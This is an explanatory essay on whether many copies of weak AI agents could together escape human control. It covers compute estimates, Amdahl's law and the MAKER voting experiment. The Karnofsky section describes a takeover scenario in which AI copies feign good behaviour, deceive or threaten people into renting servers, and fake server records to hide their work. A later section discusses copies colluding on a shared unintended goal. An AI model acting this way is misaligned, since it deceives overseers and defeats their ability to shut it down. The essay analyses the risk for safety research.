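# Large populations of individually weak AI agents as a route to loss of control

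## What the claim says and what it depends on

In AI safety research, "loss of control" means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Most writing on the subject is about one very capable system. A smaller group of writers argue that many copies of AI models that are fairly ordinary for their time could run in parallel on plentiful computing power, together reach abilities that no single copy has, and escape human control as a group.

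A group can do things that none of its members can. Suppose a letter in Finnish has to be translated into Swahili. One person reads Finnish and writes English, and another reads English and writes Swahili. Neither can translate the letter alone, but together they can. Ten copies of the Finnish reader could not, because they all lack the same skill. A population of identical models has to get its advantage instead by splitting a job into pieces small enough for each copy, by trying many answers and keeping one that passes a check, or by getting through more work in a day. The main empirical dispute is how much such a population can do by these methods.

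### Agents, the frontier and loss of control

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act, look at the result and choose its next action over many steps. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, not to train it. A developer pays for training once, and then pays only for inference to run each extra copy.

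A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and a sub-frontier model is clearly less capable than the best models of its date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run.

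Most later work uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It covers scenarios in which "one or more" general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", so a large population of systems can qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise includes scenarios that range from a single system to many. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has narrower wording that refers to a single model, describing humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

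A large population of AI agents might make control harder to regain even if it added nothing to what any copy could do. The owner of one closed model can stop it with a single decision, but stopping a million copies of an open-weight model on rented machines in forty countries requires everyone who hosts them to cooperate. This difficulty matters because *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme of responses on the difference between control that is "extremely costly" to regain and control that is "impossible" to regain.

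Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that the capabilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the behaviour first. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell well short of the capabilities needed. Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. A population could in principle make up for some of this, since a fresh copy can continue from the notes of one that has lost track, but it would not help with a failure that every copy shares, such as failing the identity checks.

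### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The usual vocabulary comes from chapter 3 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence.

EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains, so no existing company or scientific community qualifies. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. More chimpanzees, or faster ones, would not produce a physics paper.

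The three forms suit different work. The collective form suits a job that splits into independent parts, while speed suits a long chain of steps that each depend on the last. Bostrom calls what a system can do by itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building something better suited to the task. He argues that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. A collective could assign a very large number of its members to designing better minds, or become so tightly integrated that it was closer to one large mind than to a group of small ones. A speed superintelligence could do centuries of research in a short time, and a quality superintelligence could work out how to build faster hardware or organise copies of itself.

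This is why a collective of limited members would matter even to someone who fears only quality superintelligence. But Bostrom's equivalence holds between systems that are already superintelligent, so it gives no reason to think that a crowd of weak agents would become superintelligent.

The collective form also has drawbacks that the others avoid. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that the task must be divisible, that the parts spend effort communicating, and that no part gets faster. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. The guide considers diversity of knowledge and approach a possible advantage of groups, but discounts it because a single fast system could try varied approaches at different times.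 Copies of one model would have little of that diversity anyway.

In the discussion under the guide, a reader, PhilGoetz, offered science as a warning. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and he guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much. On his account, adding scientists hardly increased total output because a field has limited attention for its members' work. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on graphene said each experiment there was substantially harder than the last. PhilGoetz's analysis is weak evidence because he had not put it online, but the same disagreement applies to AI agents. If attention is what limits a group, digital workers can get around the limit through shared memory and arbitrary duplication,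 which Bostrom lists among their advantages. Adding workers of the same ability will help less and less, however, if the problems themselves get harder.

### Two senses of "weak"

A model can be weak because it is sub-frontier, meaning less capable than the best current models, or because it is below a capability threshold, the level of measured ability or training compute at which a law or company policy requires extra safeguards. People often confuse the two, but a model can easily be weak in one sense and not the other. The frontier moves every few months, whereas thresholds usually stay fixed. Early on, even the best model in the world may be below every threshold, while later, models that trail the best by half a year may be well above one.

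The capability of "sub-frontier" models is rising, and the rate is easiest to measure in open-weight models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. So the gap was not closing, at least on this measure, but both open-weight and frontier models were improving. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150.0, and the uncertainty ranges overlap so heavily that it is safest to treat the two as level. GPT-5.5 came out three days after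 Kimi K2.6 and scores 158.2. Kimi K2.6 was therefore sub-frontier from its first week, though about as capable as OpenAI's best model of eight months earlier.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cyber ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but was still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

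A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Later that month, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet shipped to users into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An agent that runs on GLM-5.3 is weak in the sub-frontier sense. Whether it is weak in the threshold sense depends on whose threshold one applies, and the answer may have nothing to do with ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly no open ones so far.

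### The argument in five steps

The argument that weak agents could cause a loss of control has five steps, and different evidence would settle each one.

1. Somebody can run very many copies. This is a question about chips, electricity and money, and the writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate of the number is the usual starting point. Estimates of inference capacity that leave room for huge populations at a useful speed count in favour. Evidence that weak models burn so much compute per finished task that only small groups are affordable counts against.

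2. Together the copies can do what one cannot. They need decomposition, which means breaking a task into subtasks that separate agents can do, and usually a verifier, meaning a test or other procedure that tells right answers from wrong ones. What works against them is correlated error, the tendency of copies to make the same mistakes. The step gains support if a team of weak agents beats a single agent that had the same total compute, and gains much more if the team beats a frontier model. It loses support if teams stop improving after a few members, or succeed only where a person has cut up the task and supplied the check.

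3. They can coordinate without human design. Developers already build multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task through messages, shared memory or a coordinating agent, and there a person decides who does what. The argument needs more than that, namely agents that find each other and divide the work unprompted, as in Google DeepMind's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which general ability emerges from many narrower agents. Groups that set up their own channels and division of labour would count for it (the 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated in July 2026 are the obvious candidate), and large open populations that talk a great deal and build nothing would count against it.

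4. The group's effort can turn against what humans want. This is the propensity condition of Bengio and colleagues, applied to a crowd. If a model has acquired a goal that its developer did not intend, every copy has it, which gives the copies a ready basis for collusion, that is, secret cooperation at others' expense. A bad goal may not even be necessary, since many small steps that each look reasonable can add up to something nobody would have approved. Groups that do things which their members refuse to do alone, or which no one asked for, are evidence for this step. Groups whose members refuse, object or alert a human, and go on doing so as the group grows, are evidence against it.

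5. Safeguards aimed at single frontier models miss it. If the tests before release and the legal duties all attach to one model's scores or one model's training compute, a dangerous combination of unremarkable models sets off none of them. Rules and tests of that kind support the step. Rules that attach to a whole deployment, or monitoring by the companies that rent out the computers, would weaken it.

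The claim needs all five conditions. Without the copies there are only a few agents, and a human team can watch a few agents. If the copies gain nothing from working together, the result is a lot of mediocre work, perhaps a nuisance. If the coordination depends on human design, the designers can usually switch it off. The remaining danger is then that people deliberately release highly agentic systems, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists separately. A capable group that never works against human wishes is just a productive workforce. And if existing safeguards would catch the group, weak agents may still be dangerous, but they do not get around the precautions that governments and companies have taken against strong ones.

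Which models were running matters most at the second step. If a group of frontier agents does something startling, that is evidence about coordination and perhaps about propensity, but it doesn't show whether numbers can make up for individual weakness. Such a demonstration is relevant in another way, because open-weight models lag the frontier. If that lag stays between four and seven months, freely downloadable models will match the individual ability of those agents within a year, and anyone with enough inference compute could then try the same thing. Agents of that ability would by then be sub-frontier. They might well exceed a threshold set in the meantime, and because the weights are published, there would be no single owner to enforce it on.

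## Karnofsky's estimate of how many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI could overpower humanity even if no system were cleverer than a person. His argument depended on how many copies could run, and he took his figures from the "biological anchors" report, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train and run a transformative AI system.

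The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other tells him how long the training computation could have kept a copy running:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 3 × 10^8 copy-years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing as training took to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

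The estimate divides training compute by the compute needed to run one copy, so a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036. He chose both to fit human-level AI arriving around that year, and says that her central values would give more copies at a later date. Changing only the running figure to her central value would reduce his 300 million copies to 30 million. Chips that serve a model also spend much of their time waiting for memory. In its own 2025 estimate, Epoch AI put their useful output at 5% to 30% of the peak, which could reduce Karnofsky's 300 million to between 15 and 90 million.

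### Why Karnofsky thinks numbers are enough

Karnofsky thinks AI would be dangerous even without the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom and others had imagined, which would let it break into any computer, manipulate anyone and invent weapons beyond human reach. He finds such powers plausible, but his estimate assumes only that each AI copy can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Together the copies would outnumber the staff of Google or Intel by more than 1,000 to one and the American armed forces by more than 100 to one, and they would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

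He expects the number to grow from there. The copies could do well-paid work in software, science or trading and use the money to rent more hardware. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same chips. He compares the result to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even if they were no cleverer than we are.

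Karnofsky argues in a long appendix that people might not be able to stop the copies by switching off the servers. He thinks the copies would behave well until they saw a real chance of winning, as revolutionaries often do, and would meanwhile look for machines that nobody could shut down. They might get people to rent servers for them through payment, deception or threats, or fake the records on a company's own servers so that the staff saw only useful work. He thinks rationing human-level AI would not remove the problem either, and borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped copy could break into a few servers, earn money and rent more, while appearing to be a small trading firm.

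Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. He also assumes that every copy has human-level skill. His estimate therefore supports only the first step of the argument about weak agents, that somebody can run very many copies. In a footnote, he says a developer might run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and that total productivity should be at least as high as with the human-level copies. That is true if the developer picks whichever mix works best, but it gives no reason to expect that the best mix would be a large number of small models.

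### The sum with figures from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens (short words or pieces of words) OpenAI could produce per day with GPT-5. It thought OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used 44% of it for inference. That is 480,000 chips' worth, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's message traffic came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

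How many workers that makes depends on how many tokens a day's work takes, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person for the same work. It typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks, collected by the research organisation METR, that take a human an hour. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

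Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, 33 times what OpenAI had for inference. If all the operating chips had run only GPT-5, Epoch AI's figure of 7 million would have risen to about 230 million. If each copy had instead needed the 10^14 FLOP per second that Karnofsky assumed, the same chips could have run only about 40 million copies around the clock. GPT-5 needs 20 to 120 times less compute than he assumed to produce tokens at the pace of human thought, so his assumption was cautious. But he was describing a far more capable system, since GPT-5 could not do everything a remote worker does.

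A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also for Epoch AI, counted agents directly. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply, so Li and Bye took projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. For the most capable models of 2026, this gives 33 to 171 million agents, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model from a Chinese company, it gives about 1.9 billion. A chip that can run one frontier agent can thus run between 11 and 58 DeepSeek agents. Because agents don't need nights or weekends off, Li and Bye equate the frontier agents' working hours to those of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents' to those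 of 8 billion.

These figures are capacities, and fewer agents may run in practice because data centres may open late and chips are also used for other work, including training. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion an upper bound. Chips can also perform worse than researchers' models predict. Epoch AI tested its index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once against the open-weight model Kimi K3, and a GB300 managed about half the predicted throughput, according to a Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That gap does not apply directly to the 1.9 billion figure, for which Li and Bye used measured serving benchmarks, but it shows how imprecise such numbers are. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by the same index, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times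 in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

Other people's estimates for the recent past are much lower. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour on tasks that models already solve. The roughly 4 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2024 would then supply 8 million workers at any moment. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal site 01.me, puts the worldwide figure at 6.8 million in early 2026. One of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI providers, so that method comes closer to measuring how much AI work people bought than how much the chips could do.

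| Estimate | What it counts | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Computing used to train the first human-level AI | Hypothetical | 300 million copies for a year |
| caseymilkweed | All chips installed at the end of 2024 | Models of the time | 8 million workers |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| 01.me | The world in early 2026 | Several price tiers | 6.8 million workers on 40-hour weeks |
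| Li and Bye | Memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | Frontier models of 2026 | 33 to 171 million agents at once |
| Li and Bye | Memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion agents at once |

The price of tokens limits who could run such a population. 01.me puts an AI worker's output at 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second for 160 hours. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's frontier model of September 2026, costs $20 per million output tokens, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. One worker would cost about $1,150 a month, or $7 an hour, excluding input tokens, and a million would cost over $1.1 billion a month. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* gives $0.07 per million tokens, as of October 2024, for a model as good as GPT-3.5. A million of those workers would cost about $4 million a month, which a medium-sized criminal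 gang could probably afford. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and would make a very poor agent.

Today's expensive abilities will not stay expensive for long, though. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In an example from the same research, reported by the Portuguese site Pplware in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a test of doctoral-level science questions at $0.30 per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest at first, by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given level and 32% a quarter two years later. Developers may train models specifically for such tests, and a good score is not the same as useful work, so the cost of a competent agent has probably fallen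 more slowly.

### Speed and Amdahl's law

All these estimates are of how much work can go on at once. Extra copies are a poor substitute for faster ones when the goal is to finish a single piece of work sooner.

At 100 tokens a second, a model produces text about 12 times faster than a person thinks, by Epoch AI's measure of human thought, but it also needs more tokens to do the same work. If it uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do what a person does in an hour, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it finishes in 17 minutes to nearly three hours. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects much faster systems by the end of 2027, with a leading company using 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That forecast is for superintelligent models, most of them running on specialised inference chips.

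The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula for what extra workers can do for a single task. If a fraction s of the task has to happen in sequence and N workers can share the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 hours, including 5 hours of steps that each depend on the last. A thousand copies could do the other 95 hours of work in under six minutes, but the 5 hours would remain, so the project would take about 5.1 hours, 19.6 times faster than with one copy. Even a million copies, or Karnofsky's 300 million, could not finish in less than 5 hours, so adding copies can never make the project more than 20 times faster. If the thousand copies each ran ten times faster, the sequential steps would also take less time, and the project would take about half an hour.

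The formula leaves out the time that workers spend explaining things to each other and fitting the pieces together, so real teams do worse than it predicts. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

Amdahl's law applies to a single task of fixed size. A thousand copies working on a thousand separate tasks do a thousand times as much work as one copy, and the law sets no ceiling on that total. Much of the work Karnofsky's population does is of this kind, such as earning money in many small ways, recruiting many people or looking for weaknesses in many companies' computers. Designing a new weapon or a better AI involves a longer chain of dependent steps, so the law is a real obstacle there. A population of slow, weak agents should therefore worry people most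 when a plan consists of many separate attempts and needs only a few successes. The Ringelmann study addresses the separate question of whether extra copies also improve the answer to a single question.

### Objections

Some critics would say that the number of copies means little because modern models use so much computing power on each task. Reasoning models write long workings before answering, and agents reread their own history at every step. In August 2026, more than 85% of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from stored text that the model had already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Rereading takes much less computation than processing text afresh, but the text has to stay in the chip's memory. Li and Bye allow for part of this by starting from memory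 supply.

Even so, the work was already cheap in 2025. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour-long software task on GPT-5 at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. But this holds only for tasks the model can finish, and Epoch AI notes that people could do many tasks that models could not, however much inference compute they used. Running a weak model 10,000 times on a task it always fails costs a lot of money and produces nothing, so a low price per token does not mean the task can be done cheaply.

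Experiments and physical work also take time that extra copies can't shorten. A cell culture grows at its own rate, and a large training run occupies a data centre until it finishes. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme perhaps five times faster. If Amdahl's law described that programme, about 11% of it would be sequential, and unlimited resources would make it only nine times faster. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research will have advanced less than digital research by 2030, though it expects a strong incentive to get past the physical bottlenecks. Karnofsky answers that the copies could hire or trick people into doing the physical work, or operate robots remotely. A population without bodies could therefore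 act in the world, but only at the speed of people and machines. The objection seems to me strong against scenarios in which large numbers of copies bring rapid technological breakthroughs, and weak against those in which the copies act mainly through computer networks.

The objection about who owns the computing power is stronger. Anyone who can run a million weak agents could use the same computing power to run fewer strong ones. By Li and Bye's figures, the chips that run a million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro could run between 17,000 and 90,000 frontier agents. For most difficult work that is probably the better use, and any company with a frontier model could choose it. If such a company lost control of its systems, its best model would be a greater threat than a large number of its small ones.

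Epoch AI found that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These firms can watch what runs on their machines and cut customers off, so stopping a rogue population might take the cooperation of fewer hosts than its size suggests.

Much of this capacity is for rent, however, so the companies that own the chips are often not the ones using them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the computing power operating at the end of 2025. With the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was still probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and uses such as recommending videos. Someone outside the frontier companies who wants a large population of agents that those companies cannot switch off has to use open-weight models,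 and so cannot choose to run 17,000 frontier agents instead of a million weaker ones.

If 480,000 H100-equivalents support 7 million workers, a million workers need about 69,000, which is less than half a percent of the world's operating supply in 2025. That is still roughly a quarter of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI agreed to rent to Anthropic, so a cloud provider would know that it had a very large customer, but it might not know who the customer was. Karnofsky points out that people generally don't need to show up in person to rent servers, and that an AI could work through a human ally or pose as an ordinary client.

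Renting computing power may get harder. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's supply, and in a deliberately simple projection the top two companies go from 20% of it to about 80% within five years. But Li and Bye warn that the supply of agents may outrun demand. Selling even a fifth of the new computing power at current prices would require customers to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers are on course for about $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027, assuming it keeps growing fivefold a year. If there aren't enough customers, chip owners will have idle machines and good reason to rent them cheaply to anyone.

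## MAKER: small models that completed a million steps without error

Having many copies of a weak model matters much more if the copies can do together what one cannot. The best direct evidence that they can is a November 2025 experiment by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT-services company. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made more than a million consecutive moves in a puzzle without a mistake. Every agent in the full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model much less capable than GPT-5.

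### How errors add up

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575. No single move is hard, but each one starts from the position that the last one left. According to Cognizant's own account (2025), every move had to be correct.

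Suppose an agent gets each move right with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting n moves right in a row is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 moves, about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 moves, and less than 1 in 10^4,500 for all 1,048,575 moves. Even an agent that averaged one error per thousand moves would have no realistic chance of finishing without a mistake, and one that averaged one error per million would do so only about a third of the time.

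*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on how unreliable problem-solvers combine, states the general rule that when a result is right only if every stage is right, the chain is no more reliable than its worst stage. If the errors are independent, the chain's reliability is the product of the stages' reliabilities.

Real models do worse than multiplying their per-step success rates predicts. An agent that writes out a long solution has to keep working from its own earlier output, and its accuracy falls as that text gets longer. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models complete a combined task less often than their success on the separate parts implies, and that larger models have the same gap. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Apple had tested reasoning models on the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues report that those models did well with up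 to five or six disks, then their success rate fell to zero. For Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, Cognizant puts the collapse slightly later, beyond eight disks, which take only 255 moves.

The Towers of Hanoi is a harsh test because in most real work a person or an agent can notice and fix a mistake later. Meyerson and colleagues accept this but argue that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any error, and that a strict test exposes kinds of error that a lenient one would miss.

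### One move per agent

MAKER gives each agent a single move. The agent receives the rules, the solution method, the previous move and the current position of every disk. It returns its move and the new position, and a program passes both to the next agent. Agents don't see the rest of the history, which could confuse them as it grew longer. An agent could still make a mistake at any of over a million steps, but each answer is short enough for a program to compare with the answers of other copies.

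The program does this by voting. Several copies answer the same question independently, and it keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. If the right answer has only one wrong answer to beat, its probability of winning the vote is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

where p is the probability that a single agent gets the step right and k is the lead needed to win.

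The formula comes from pairing each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead with the same sequence with right and wrong votes swapped. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (p ÷ (1 − p))^k. Because that factor is the same for every pair, it is also the odds that the right answer wins. An agent with p = 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. With k = 3, the vote has odds of 99^3 to 1, or about 970,000 to 1.

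Those odds are not quite good enough for 1,048,575 steps, because the chance that every vote goes the right way is only about 34%. A lead of four votes raises the odds to 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to about 99%. One extra vote per step therefore makes a perfect run very likely. The formula gives these chances of a perfect run with 20 disks:

| Lead needed (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
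|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

### What reliability costs

Meyerson and colleagues turn the formula round to find the smallest lead that gives a chosen probability t of completing all s steps:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) ÷ ln((1 − p) ÷ p), rounded up

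The lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If p is 0.99 and t is 95%, a million steps need k = 4, while the billion or so steps of a 30-disk puzzle need k = 6. Each vote moves the lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) votes and the whole task takes about

s × k ÷ (2p − 1)

calls to the model. The cost therefore grows slightly faster than the length of the task, in proportion to s ln s.

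By the same formula, an agent that is right 99% of the time needs about four votes per step for a 95% chance of a perfect run. An agent that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 42 votes for the same chance, which takes about 210 votes per step. Voting can make up for the weaker agent's errors, but its model would have to cost less than a fiftieth as much per call to be worth using.

The size of each agent's job matters even more. If every agent makes m moves before the vote, their whole sequences have to match, and the cost per step rises by a factor of 1 ÷ p^(m − 1). At p = 0.99, having each agent make 100 moves roughly doubles the cost of the 20-disk puzzle, and having each make 1,000 multiplies it by about 17,000. These increases are somewhat smaller than the formula alone gives because longer jobs need a slightly smaller lead in the vote.

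The votes on one move can run in parallel, but the next move has to wait for the result. At one second per move, the puzzle would take 12 days however many copies were available, because almost all of the work is sequential in the sense of Amdahl's law. For the same reason, MAKER does not need a large population at any one moment. Three copies are enough for most moves, and a single copy answering the same question three times would do just as well, only more slowly. MAKER gets its reliability by using more inference compute.

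### Discarding suspect answers

MAKER also discards answers that look wrong before it counts the votes, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. It rejects any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. GPT-4.1 mini gets roughly one in a thousand short answers wrong, but around 10% of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one sample, the agent had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk, but it wrongly treated a disk underneath the smallest one as movable. It found three "only" moves, wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit then in force.

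Few answers are that long, so discarding them hardly changes the average error rate. It helps by removing errors that several copies share. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, they would have expected one or two such steps in the whole puzzle. They found many more when they allowed long answers and used a program to repair bad formatting, and fewer when they discarded long or badly formatted answers.

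Discarding an answer replaces a possible error with a gap, which is far easier to deal with because another copy can fill it. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes to predict how much of a task a team of agents will resolve when its members time out, abstain or lose messages. The theory assumes that every answer that gets through is correct, and it leaves out confident mistakes and correlated failures, which MAKER's filter would miss if they arrived in a short, tidy answer.

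### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a random sample of steps. The models included the small closed models GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, the reasoning model o3-mini, and five open models ranging from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Kimi K2, with a trillion. Each model's error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so the researchers could predict the cost of a million steps from a test on a few thousand.

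o3-mini made the fewest errors per step, and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token among the closed models. Neither was the cheapest way to finish the puzzle. Among the closed models that was GPT-4.1 mini, while GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had the lowest projected cost overall. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one that hosted the open models. They calculated that a more expensive reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, simply because it would have had to answer a million times.

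GPT-4.1 mini needed k = 3 for a 95% chance of success, which comes to about 3.15 million calls. At that volume, each extra tenth of a cent per call adds about $3,150 to the total. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini instead of the other closed models saves thousands of dollars.

MAKER solved the puzzle without error, and would also have done so under a simpler rule in which the first answer to get three votes wins. Nearly all the calls were for the first three votes on each step. After that, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as predicted.

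Step 10,241 took 18 votes, and an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would almost never need that many. Disk 2 was on top of one peg, and the right move was to put it on disk 13. The agents that got it wrong read the list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted their votes separately. The right answer's lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples, so it was probably the most likely answer even without the split. But the system was much more likely to make a mistake on this step than its average error rate suggests.

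In an earlier check, GPT-4.1 mini ran twice over the same 10,000 random steps and never got the same step wrong both times. At one error in a thousand, though, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could rule out strong correlation between errors but not a handful of steps among the million that the model tends to get wrong.

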